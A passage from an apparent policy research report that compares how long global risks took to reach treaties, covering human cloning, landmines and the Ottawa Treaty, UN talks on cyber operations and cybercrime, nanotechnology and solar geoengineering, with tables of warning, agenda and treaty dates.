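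There is still no worldwide treaty, so this case is censored, meaning that only a minimum waiting time is known. The European protocol does not count because it is regional.

Heritable editing is hard to place in the same table because European governments banned it in one clause of a wider convention 18 years before the CRISPR warnings. WHO's leadership set up its panel three years and nine months after those warnings. The panel was created without a decision by member governments, so it does not count as an agenda entry by the standard applied to mirror life.

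| | Human cloning, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning date | May 1971 |
| Agenda entry | 14 May 1997, by World Health Assembly resolution |
| Negotiating mandate | December 2004, for a declaration only |
| Binding global instrument | None yet |
| Agenda lag | 26 years |
| Treaty lag | At least 29 years 6 months |
| Negotiation time | Treaty negotiations never started |

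## Landmines, 1992–1997

The UN committee on cloning never even agreed on a mandate. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines reached a similar deadlock in 1996 and got round it by negotiating elsewhere. Fourteen months after Canada's foreign minister proposed a treaty, 122 countries signed one in Ottawa, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Armies had been laying mines in enormous numbers, and civilians had been stepping on them, since the Second World War.

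### The weak protocol of 1980

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire. It costs a few dollars, needs nobody to aim it and can stay dangerous for decades. As early as the 1950s, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, singled out mines for the harm they did (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, 2019). In 1956 it published draft rules that would have required armies to map their minefields and hand over the maps after the fighting, but governments did not adopt the rules.

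In 1980 governments agreed on a protocol about mines as part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate injury. The protocol prohibited armies from directing mines at civilians and required them to record the locations of minefields they had planned in advance. For mines laid in a hurry, armies only had to try to record the locations. The rules covered wars between states but not civil wars, in which fighters laid a great many mines over the following decade. The protocol did not limit the production or sale of mines and provided no way to check compliance. By 1992 most states had still not joined.

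### What changed around 1990

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, and the factions in Cambodia signed a peace agreement in 1991. Refugees started going home across mined land, and aid workers followed them. Rae McGrath, a British aid specialist, founded the Mines Advisory Group (MAG) in 1989 in response to the harm mines were causing in both countries. In September 1991, Physicians for Human Rights and Asia Watch, a branch of Human Rights Watch, published a report on Cambodia that called for an outright ban on landmines.

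Surgeons supplied the most detailed evidence. That December, two ICRC surgeons, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, described in the *British Medical Journal* 757 mine patients from two hospitals. People who stood on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg in the explosion, used the most blood and operating time, and always needed a further amputation. Fragments from a mine exploding nearby caused scattered wounds, often to the head, chest or abdomen. People who picked up a mine had severe injuries to their arms and faces. These three patterns matched how mines are meant to work, so armies could not easily blame the injuries on careless use.

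Keck and Sikkink's claim about bodily harm fits landmines almost perfectly, but it does not explain the timing, because mines had done the same harm in Vietnam in the 1960s and 1970s. By 1990 the people treating the victims belonged to international organisations with offices in Western capitals, and the end of the Cold War had probably made generals less insistent on keeping mines. No focusing event put the issue on the agenda. Mines injure people one or two at a time, mostly in places without reporters. Princess Diana's walk through an Angolan minefield in January 1997 brought enormous publicity, but governments had already been discussing a ban for some time.

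### The campaign for a ban

In 1991 Bobby Muller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation hired Jody Williams, an American activist, to organise an international campaign. In October 1992 six groups met in New York to form the steering committee of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They were Muller's foundation, MAG, Medico International, Handicap International, Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch.

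Campaigners asked for a total ban on using, making, stockpiling and trading anti-personnel mines. The alternative was a set of rules about mapping, fencing and timers that only specialists could understand. A total ban was easier to explain. It was also easier to police, because if every mine is illegal, nobody has to work out whether an army laid a particular one properly. The Acheson–Lilienthal group had given much the same reason for international ownership of uranium plants.

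The ICRC's leaders were sceptical at first and preferred mines that destroyed themselves after a set time, but they endorsed a ban in February 1994. The campaign then made its case with photographs of amputees and with figures on casualties, lost farmland and the burden on hospitals. Some of the figures were unreliable. When the Nobel Committee gave the campaign and Williams the Peace Prize in October 1997, it wrote that there were probably more than one hundred million mines in the ground. A year later the US State Department cut its own estimate to between 60 and 70 million. The argument remained persuasive because it rested on injuries that doctors had seen. In 1996 the ICRC also published a study of 26 conflicts by a retired British brigadier, who found that mines had rarely decided the outcome of a battle. This finding mattered to defence ministries, which were unlikely to give up a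 weapon on humanitarian grounds alone.

Governments also took up the issue. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines, and in September 1994 President Bill Clinton told the Assembly that the world should eventually eliminate them.

### Why Canada left the UN forum

At France's request, a conference to review the 1980 protocol opened in Vienna in September 1995. The CCW worked by consensus, and three weeks of talks on mines failed to produce an agreement. Two further sessions in Geneva ended in May 1996 with an amended protocol that also covered civil wars. New mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them, and at least 90 percent of mines outside fenced and guarded areas had to destroy themselves within 30 days. States could delay meeting some of these requirements for nine years. Campaigners complained that the new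 rules would mostly encourage armies to buy newer mines.

Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa that October. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 50 states came, along with 24 observers. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. He had not warned most of the delegations, and no text existed.

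Austria drafted a treaty, which governments discussed in Vienna and Bonn. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 governments signed a declaration that they would negotiate a comprehensive ban in Oslo that September. Governments that had not signed could attend only as observers, so the negotiating governments had already accepted the treaty's purpose. They could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote if necessary, and they finished in less than three weeks.

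The Clinton administration had first taken the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked body in Geneva that also works by consensus, where negotiations never began. It joined the Oslo talks at the last moment and asked for an exception for Korea, a long delay, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines it packaged with anti-tank mines, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew from the talks the day before the conference adopted the text. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have held out for those terms or blocked the treaty.

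The failure in Geneva is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since it concerned the same weapon in the same year. The comparison is imperfect because supporters of a ban had little reason to work hard in Geneva once Ottawa looked more promising.

### What the treaty gained and lost

Governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, on 3 and 4 December 1997. Members promise never to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years, clear their mined land within ten, and accept the treaty without reservations. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

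The treaty went ahead without China and Russia, which held well over half of the world's stockpiled mines by the campaign's later estimates. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas also stayed out. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly survey, counted 166 states inside the treaty and 31 outside.

Members have nevertheless done a great deal. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The treaty's effect on countries that have not joined is harder to judge. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that for many years the United States made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and was the largest funder of mine clearance. American campaigners and allies inside the treaty could put pressure on Washington. Russia faced no comparable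 pressure, and its army laid mines in Chechnya soon after the treaty took effect.

### The gatekeepers

The landmine campaign was one of several that might have started in the early 1990s. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, asked why campaigners take up some weapons and ignore others that seem just as bad. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, which became the subject of bans, with depleted uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons, which then had no serious prospect of one. She concluded that the best-connected organisations in a network largely decide which issues are taken up. In humanitarian disarmament, these gatekeepers are the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. When they adopt an issue, smaller groups and funders tend to follow. When they decline, the issue gets little attention, even if activists have worked on it for years.

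Carpenter and three colleagues then tried to find out how such organisations choose. Duck of Minerva's *The Top 12 Emerging Human Security Issues of the Next Decade* describes the design, which consisted of six focus groups with 43 people from organisations prominent in the field of human security. The researchers asked them which important problems had received too little attention, and also had them discuss particular neglected issues. The results appeared in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), which sorts the participants' reasons into five sets:

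- the qualities of the person or group promoting the issue
- the qualities of the organisation that might adopt it
- the wider political context
- the nature of the issue itself
- relations within the network, such as whether the issue would compete with a partner's cause

When practitioners assessed specific issues, they relied much more consistently on the last two. When they described their work in general, they stressed what donors, governments and the media cared about, according to a summary of the project on Grantome. But when faced with a particular issue, they said that it was too controversial, too hard to measure or in conflict with something the network already supported. Carpenter's 2014 book, *"Lost" Causes*, gives the example of activists against infant male circumcision. They could not show Amnesty International medical proof of harm, the people they accused were parents,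 and WHO was promoting circumcision to reduce the spread of AIDS.

Focus group participants may leave out their less flattering reasons in front of their peers. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book makes the related criticism that Carpenter does not examine the special interests that might shape a gatekeeper's decision, though she accepts that advocates are not purely altruistic. She also acknowledges that a trigger event can sometimes carry an unsuitable issue onto the agenda, but gives no examples.

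Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen identify one such interest, professional ambition. They interviewed campaigners, traced their careers across six disarmament campaigns, and found the same small group of specialists moving from one to the next. They argue that a new campaign starts when the last one ends and its staff need a new use for their skills, and that organisations join quickly for fear of losing control of the issue. They note that the ICRC, the leading authority on mines, joined the landmine campaign sixteen months after its launch, so it seems to have acted more as a follower than a gatekeeper.

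The landmine evidence is mixed. Human Rights Watch, which was a gatekeeper along with the ICRC, helped found the campaign, so the campaign always had a gatekeeper's support. The career argument explains what came afterwards better than why the campaign began, since in 1992 its staff could not have come from an earlier campaign of this kind. Carpenter's theory fits killer robots well, which most campaigners ignored until Human Rights Watch took them up in 2012, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. It explains less about governments. A gatekeeper can turn a grievance into a campaign, but the ICRC and Human Rights Watch both wanted a landmine ban throughout the second half of the CCW review and did not get one.

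### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

The Vienna conference that failed to agree on mines did adopt a protocol, on 13 October 1995, banning lasers designed specifically to cause permanent blindness. The ICRC had held four expert meetings on these weapons between 1989 and 1991, and its publicity used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, governments were persuaded by the argument that such a laser would cost no more than a rifle, so it would soon reach terrorists and repressive governments, and rich countries would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. Armies concluded that they would be better off if nobody had it.

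Landmines and blinding lasers came before the same governments under the same consensus rule. No army's plans yet included blinding lasers, whereas mines protected borders that several powerful states cared about. The US Defense Department had renounced blinding lasers shortly before the conference adopted the protocol banning them, and the protocol still lets armies use lasers for aiming and for disabling equipment. Consensus therefore delays a ban only if some state with a vote wants to keep the weapon. When none does, it has the advantage of bringing everyone in, as with the laser protocol, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined.

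Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) credits civil society with driving the bans on blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions. The organization was a leading campaigner for all three bans, and for the laser ban it probably mattered as much that armies had little to give up.

Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and then behave like mines. In 2003 the landmine campaign's steering committee, plus one new member, set up a coalition against them. Human Rights Watch and MAG had at first wanted only a moratorium, but the coalition soon called for a complete ban, as the landmine campaign had. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 gave the coalition a vivid example. When the CCW again failed to agree on negotiations that November, Norway invited willing governments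 to Oslo. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it that December, again without the three great powers.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Russia's absence from the Mine Ban Treaty mattered little to its neighbours while they felt safe. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) reports that Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded in 2004 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, these countries lacked a weapon that Russia had.

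In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the antipersonnel landmine treaty, saying that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated" (ABC News, *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*). Finland's government reached the same conclusion the next month. All five countries gave notice between 27 June and 20 August. According to MAG, the withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Finland now plans to acquire a million mines (Overton 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*).

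The treaty's rules gave members that wanted to leave a reason to hurry, because a country that thinks it might need mines in a war has to leave while it is still at peace. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

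The five withdrawals are weak evidence that a treaty without the great powers fails when it is needed. The five states are a small part of the membership, and all of them border Russia or its ally Belarus. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes the Finnish decision mainly to new assessments of Russian tactics in Ukraine, but also to political changes in Finland and the United States. Russian membership would not have guaranteed compliance, since the American government had accused Russia of breaking a treaty on medium-range missiles that it belonged to.

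Members of the mine ban treaty that face an armed state outside it get no restraint in return for their own. They rely instead on allies, the stigma attached to mines and a calm border, all of which can weaken at the same time. Abramson reports that in December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that would let American commanders use mines anywhere. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

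### Dates and lags

Landmines need two columns because governments took up the problem twice. The first column runs from the ICRC's draft rules of 1956, the earliest qualifying warning, to the 1980 protocol. A UN conference set up a working group on mines in September 1979, which counts as both agenda entry and negotiating mandate. Counting from a longer ICRC report of 1973 would cut the agenda lag to about six years.

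The second column treats the call for a ban as a new issue, beginning with the 1991 report on Cambodia. It measures how fast the campaign worked, but it makes governments look quicker to act than they were, because they had known about the harm for decades. If mines count as a single issue, the ban came 18 years and 2 months after they reached the international agenda.

| | 1980 protocol | Mine Ban Treaty |
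|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 1956 | September 1991 |
| Agenda entry | September 1979 | 16 December 1993, by General Assembly resolution |
| Negotiating mandate | September 1979, by the UN conference on conventional weapons | June 1997, by the Brussels declaration |
| Binding global instrument | 10 October 1980 | 3 December 1997 |
| Agenda lag | About 23 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Treaty lag | 1 year 1 month | 3 years 11 months |
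| Negotiation time | 1 year 1 month | Under 3 weeks, from 1 September 1997 |

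## Cyber operations, 1998–2026

In a cyber operation, a government uses computer code to spy on, disrupt or damage another country's systems. Russia raised the issue at the UN in 1998, before anyone had carried out a large attack and without a disaster or campaign to draw attention to it. Landmines, by contrast, had maimed people for decades before governments took them up as a separate problem. Since 1998, governments have agreed on voluntary norms for cyber operations and a permanent forum, but as of 2026 they have not started negotiating a treaty on their own conduct.

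### Russia's resolution

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General about "information weapons". Russia's UN ambassador circulated his text to all members as *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 1998). Ivanov conceded that the threat was "perhaps for the time being only potential", but thought such weapons might have an effect comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. He attached a draft resolution to ask governments whether to create legal regimes prohibiting the most dangerous information weapons.

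Russia dropped the ban from its revised draft of 2 November, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), and asked only whether governments should develop "international principles" to make networks more secure and help fight terrorism and crime. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 4 December 1998. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN First Committee Condemns Nuclear Testing, Backs Fissban Negotiations* (1998), several delegations found it ambiguous. The resolution invited governments to send in their views and put the subject on the next year's agenda, so they had little reason to vote against it.

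### What Russia wanted and why the United States resisted

Russia wanted a treaty like those limiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, most likely because the United States was far ahead. Nextgov's *DOD faces infowar controls* (1999) quotes a Russian spokesman denying that this was the motive, but *Cyber Norm Emergence at the United Nations* (Maurer, 2011) cites Russian defence ministry experts who argued that Washington had no incentive to limit a technology in which it led.

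The Russian government also worried about what people read. In 1999 it gave the UN a definition of information weapons that included "the mass manipulation of a State's population", quoted in Tikk's *Cyber arms control and resilience*. Under a treaty with that definition, a government could treat foreign news or support for dissidents as an attack. American and European officials suspected that this was much of the reason Russia wanted such a treaty.

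American officials had practical objections too. Companies and armies can use the same software, so inspectors would have nothing to count. John Pike, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, called the Russian proposal "pointless and hopeless" for that reason. Officials also expected that governments could evade a treaty by using hackers they did not formally employ. The Pentagon also had its own plans for offensive information operations, and published a doctrine with a chapter on them in October 1998, the month Russia introduced its draft.

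Opinions in Washington differed. RAND, a research organisation, had just finished a study for the Pentagon that described several possible futures. In one, the few countries with advanced capabilities agreed not to use them first, and in another, an international regime controlled their spread. Richard Clarke, a White House security adviser at the time, later admitted personally rejecting the Russian proposal and wrote that the United States had blocked cyber arms control "almost single-handedly". By 2010 he thought the United States should reconsider.

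In 1998 American investigators discovered a long series of break-ins at military and research computers and traced them to Russia. They kept the discovery secret until the following year, so it did not affect the vote.

### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Russia reintroduced its resolution every year, and the United States largely ignored it at first (Maurer and Healey 2016). In 2004 the UN convened a group of governmental experts, a small panel of officials from selected countries that can report only if all of them agree. The 15 members, chaired by a Russian, failed to reach agreement. They disputed whether existing law was enough to govern hostile cyber operations. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, they also disputed whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it.

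In October 2005 the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution, and it kept voting against the resolution through 2008. Its opposition drew more sponsors to the resolution. Russia had been the sole sponsor until 2006, when China and seven other countries joined it, and about three dozen had joined by 2010.

In July 2010, a new group of experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that threats to information security were "among the most serious challenges of the twenty-first century". They recommended talks on norms, exchanges of information and help for poorer countries. In 2013 another group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with computers. Just Security notes that this group left the question of how it applies for further study. The experts had not settled when a cyber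 attack counts as a use of force, or what a victim may do in response.

The group of 2014–15, expanded to 20 members, produced eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, governments should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks. The infrastructure norm covers only operations that break a state's existing legal obligations, so its scope depends on how those obligations are interpreted, which governments had not agreed on. The General Assembly unanimously asked member states to be guided by the norms.

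A group of 25 then tried to agree on how the law applies, but failed in June 2017. The United States wanted the text to recognise a victim's right to self-defence and to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to an unlawful one. Cuba objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war. Tikk writes that China rejected applying the laws of war to cyberattacks at all.

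In December 2018 the General Assembly passed two competing resolutions. The Russian resolution created a working group open to every member state, and the American one created another group of 25 experts. The rivalry did less harm than it might have, since both groups reached consensus in 2021. World Politics Review's *A Breakthrough for Global Cyber Governance* called the open group's report fairly limited in content but remarkable because all 193 members had accepted it.

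A second open group met from 2021 to 2025 under Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor. It adopted three annual reports and a final report by consensus during Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026). Its most practical product was a directory of officials whom governments can contact in an incident, a modest counterpart to the 1963 hotline. In the final report, adopted on 11 July 2025, governments agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent "Global Mechanism". Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomed it but thought that great-power rivalry and new technology had outpaced the effort to write norms.

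The mechanism spent much of 2026 on procedure. In March governments elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair, after Russia complained about how officials had cleared her candidacy in advance. They did not adopt an agenda at that meeting, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. They adopted one at the first full session, in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes discussions there about ransomware, undersea cables, hackers working for governments, and AI that finds software flaws faster. Canada, Norway and Italy complained that some governments had objected to admitting particular outside organisations.

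Two smaller groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries protect it, were due to meet from 7 to 11 December. The mechanism decides by consensus, and Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights campaign group, warned that a strict reading of that rule could paralyse the mechanism.

In July Russia was still asking for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The United States and its allies still maintain that existing law is enough. Only 37 governments have published a position on what that law means, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026).

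### Whether attacks moved the talks

Russia raised cyber operations as an issue before the attacks happened, so the attacks cannot explain why the issue reached the agenda. They might still explain why governments later agreed on norms. The table lists the best-known attacks, whether or not agreement followed.

| Attack | What followed at the UN |
|---|---|
| Estonia, April–May 2007: floods of traffic blocked banks, newspapers and government sites | The United States voted against the resolution that autumn |
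| Georgia, August 2008: similar attacks during the war with Russia | The United States voted against it again |
| Stuxnet, discovered June 2010: code that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran | Experts agreed on a report in July, and the United States co-sponsored the resolution that autumn |
| Sony Pictures, November 2014: hackers destroyed data and leaked company files | Experts agreed on eleven norms in mid-2015 |
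| Ukraine, December 2015: hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers | The next expert group failed |
| WannaCry and NotPetya, May and June 2017: malicious code disabled hospitals, ports and companies in many countries | The General Assembly did not pass its usual resolution that year |

Tikk makes the best case for focusing events, arguing that the experts agreed to discuss the threat after the attacks on Estonia and Georgia. Estonia also joined the group that reported in 2010 and could describe its attack at first hand. But the General Assembly had asked for that group in December 2005, sixteen months before the attack on Estonia, and even after the attack, the vote in the autumn of 2007 showed no change in American policy.

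Stuxnet came too late to affect the 2010 report, which the experts finished in mid-July. Researchers did not publicly connect the code with Iran's nuclear programme until September. Stuxnet could have influenced the American decision to co-sponsor the resolution that autumn, although the United States had already let the 2009 text pass without a vote. Russia had also made co-sponsorship easier. Maurer notes that the 2010 text no longer asked states to define information weapons and related terms. Such definitions might have been a first step towards an arms control treaty.

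The change of American government in January 2009 fits the timing of the US shift better than the attacks on Estonia do. In November 2009 a senior Russian security official led a delegation to Washington, and two weeks later the United States agreed to discuss cyberwarfare in the UN's disarmament committee, having previously insisted on the economic committee. *In Shift, U.S. Talks to Russia on Internet Security* (Markoff and Kramer, 2009) reported that the United States was motivated by the growing number of countries developing cyberweapons and by attacks on American networks, which had grown to thousands a day. President Barack Obama was also trying to improve relations with Russia generally and negotiating a nuclear treaty. The attacks on Estonia may have contributed to the sense of danger, but they were one incident among many, and Washington acted on that danger only under a new president.

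Good relations do not fully explain these agreements either. The 2015 norms came the year after Russia annexed Crimea, and the 2025 report came in the fourth year of the war in Ukraine. Direct bargaining helped produce the progress on norms in 2015. The Carnegie Endowment points to commitments that the American and Chinese presidents made in person that September, after Washington indicted Chinese officers for hacking and threatened sanctions.

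Agreement seems to have depended mostly on how much a text would constrain the states signing it. Experts accepted voluntary norms and a principle that nobody had to interpret, but failed to agree in 2005 and 2017 when they tried to settle what the law forbids and how a victim may respond. A shock creates less pressure for rules when the governments that would have to write them are carrying out the attacks. Investigators and journalists widely attributed Stuxnet, for example, to the United States and Israel. Tikk finds that Russia and the United States are reluctant to promise restraint in operations too minor to count as a use of force, which include nearly all known operations.

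### Why crime was easier

While the expert groups argued, governments made two treaties on cybercrime. The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention for signature in November 2001. Its parties must outlaw certain acts, such as breaking into computers, and help one another collect electronic evidence. The convention had 82 parties in June 2026, many of them outside Europe, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

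Russia never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. One article allows investigators to obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government, and a senior Russian official said in 2009 that Russia would never sign while that text remained. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to draft one, over American and European opposition. Talks began in February 2022, and the Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024.

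Cybercrime treaties require governments to restrain private people, whereas a treaty on state operations would require them to restrain their own intelligence services and armed forces. A government can therefore sign the UN convention and go on spying. Each new member also makes a crime treaty more useful to the others, because victims, suspects and servers are often in different countries and the police need foreign help. Compliance with a crime treaty is partly visible, since criminal laws are public and police know whether their requests were answered, but countries cannot inspect each other's secret hacking tools. Diplomats could also model cybercrime treaties on older ones covering extradition and organised crime.

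Governments with little else in common therefore signed the UN Cybercrime Convention. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime counted 72 early signatories, including Iran, North Korea and many of their adversaries, but not the United States. India and Norway signed in September 2026. The convention needs 40 parties to enter into force, and VOV World's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of Cybercrime Convention with UN* reported that Vietnam was among the first three to ratify it.

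Even on crime, governments had to avoid the dispute about content that had divided the experts in 2005. Russia wanted the UN treaty to cover extremist material, but the negotiators left that out. Human rights groups still object that governments can use the treaty to share evidence on any offence that carries at least four years in prison under national law, which in some countries includes criticising the government. The treaty is weakest where crime and state conduct overlap, because a government that shelters hackers who serve its interests is unlikely to help convict them.

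### Dates and lags

The warning date for state operations is 1996, when RAND published *Strategic Information Warfare*, a study of how an enemy could attack American infrastructure through computer networks. In 1991 the US National Research Council had warned in *Computers at Risk* that a terrorist might soon do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb, but that report mainly concerned badly secured computers, not attacks by governments. Using 1991 as the warning date would add five years to the lag. The open working group of 2018 had a mandate to develop voluntary rules, which counts as a negotiating mandate in the same limited sense as the one for the cloning declaration. The case is censored because no treaty is in sight.

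For cybercrime, we measure from 1973, when Donn Parker and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute published an early study of computer abuse. Cybercrime reached the international agenda in 1983, when the OECD began to study how its members' criminal laws should deal with it. We do not count the Budapest Convention as global because countries outside the Council of Europe generally need an invitation to join. Counting it would cut the treaty lag to about 18 years.

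| | State operations, as of December 2026 | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 1996 | 1973 |
| Agenda entry | 4 December 1998, by General Assembly resolution | 1983, by OECD study |
| Negotiating mandate | December 2018, for voluntary rules only | December 2019, by General Assembly resolution |
| Binding global instrument | None yet | 24 December 2024 |
| Agenda lag | About 2½ years | About 10 years |
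| Treaty lag | At least 28 years | About 41 years |
| Negotiation time | Treaty negotiations never started | 2 years 5 months, from February 2022 |

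## Nanotechnology and solar geoengineering: two risks without a treaty

Governments have argued at the UN for 28 years about whether to have a treaty on cyber operations. No government seems ever to have proposed a treaty on nanotechnology, which makes materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across. Governments have twice failed to agree even on a study of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space.

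Judging how quickly new risks lead to treaties requires including risks that have no treaty. Treaties on nuclear tests, ozone and landmines took between four and eighteen years after agenda entry, but that range is no basis for predicting a treaty on a new risk within two decades, because it comes only from risks that got one. Adding nanotechnology and solar geoengineering reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, since both became well known enough for people to record what happened. Warnings that nobody took up, such as those about weapons that humanitarian campaigners passed over, leave fewer records.

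### From self-copying machines to toxic particles

The early fear about nanotechnology was of machines that could copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers" that would build things atom by atom, including more assemblers. He calculated that if each one made a copy every 1,000 seconds, a single assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough raw material. People came to call this outcome "grey goo".

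Many chemists doubted that such machines were possible. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler disputed this. But in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that nanotechnology factories would not need free-roaming replicators, and that anyone who wanted a runaway replicator would have to build it on purpose, with great difficulty.

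By then campaigners were more worried about the tiny particles that companies were already putting in sunscreens and cosmetics. Very small particles have far more surface per gram than large ones, so they can react more readily, and they can travel deep into the lungs. In April 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group that had opposed genetically modified crops, published a review of the toxicology and called for a moratorium on commercial production until governments had safety rules.

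The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology in July 2004, at the British government's request. They thought self-replicating machines too remote to need regulation, and they rejected a moratorium. But they recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, even when the same substance was already familiar in larger pieces, and that factories avoid releasing them as far as possible.

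In March 2006, about a hundred people in Germany had trouble breathing after using a household spray called Magic Nano. The incident seemed to give the campaign its focusing event, and the ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium. Within two months, German officials reported that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

### How nanotechnology became a chemicals problem

The OECD set up a Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials in September 2006. Member governments had already held a workshop on the subject in December 2005, before the German scare, so the scare was not the cause. The working party divided up common materials, including carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide, and checked whether the standard safety tests for chemicals worked on them. Most did, once laboratories changed how they prepared and measured their samples. In 2013 the OECD's governing council recommended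 that members regulate nanomaterials under their existing chemicals laws, adapted where necessary.

In 2006 the American law professors Kenneth Abbott, Gary Marchant and Douglas Sylvester suggested a framework convention like the one on ozone, under which governments would accept general duties and add specific rules later. No government took it up. Negotiators would have had to define a field that includes sunscreen, computer chips and cancer drugs, and many governments were investing heavily in it. India, for example, began funding nanotechnology in 2001, but its official documents did not mention the risks until 2010.

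People who see this outcome as neglect can point to long delays. The European Union, whose chemicals law is among the strictest, required specific safety information on nanomaterials only from January 2020, more than fifteen years after the Royal Society's advice. The requirements also depend on tonnage, so a firm making small amounts may have to test very little. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven women who had worked with a nanoparticle paint in a badly ventilated room. All had lung damage and two died, although other scientists blamed the fumes and the lack of ventilation.

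The chemicals route was probably still the right one. Experiments published in 2008 showed that long carbon nanotubes inflamed the lining of a mouse's abdomen much as asbestos does, while short or tangled ones did not. If the danger depends on the shape of a particular material, a general treaty on nanotechnology gives regulators little help in deciding what to restrict. Regulators already had laboratories and legal powers suited to that question. They used these too slowly, but a treaty on modified organisms took 26 years to arrive, so a separate negotiation on nanotechnology would hardly have been quicker.

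### An emergency measure with its own dangers

No existing regulator could take on solar geoengineering in the same way. The best-studied method would use special high-flying aircraft to release reflective particles in the stratosphere. In *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Erbach (2026) cites the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo as a natural precedent. The eruption put 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere, which cooled the world by up to half a degree for about eighteen months. Releasing roughly that much every year might cool it by up to one degree. Erbach puts the cost of a degree of cooling at tens of billions of dollars a year, which several governments could afford on their own.

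The particles would last only one to three years, so someone would have to keep replacing them, perhaps for a century. If the replacement stopped, the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two. The particles would mix through the stratosphere, so no country could cool only itself. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) notes that climate models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. Carbon dioxide would also continue to make the oceans more acidic. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) concludes that the technique could mask warming but not fix it.

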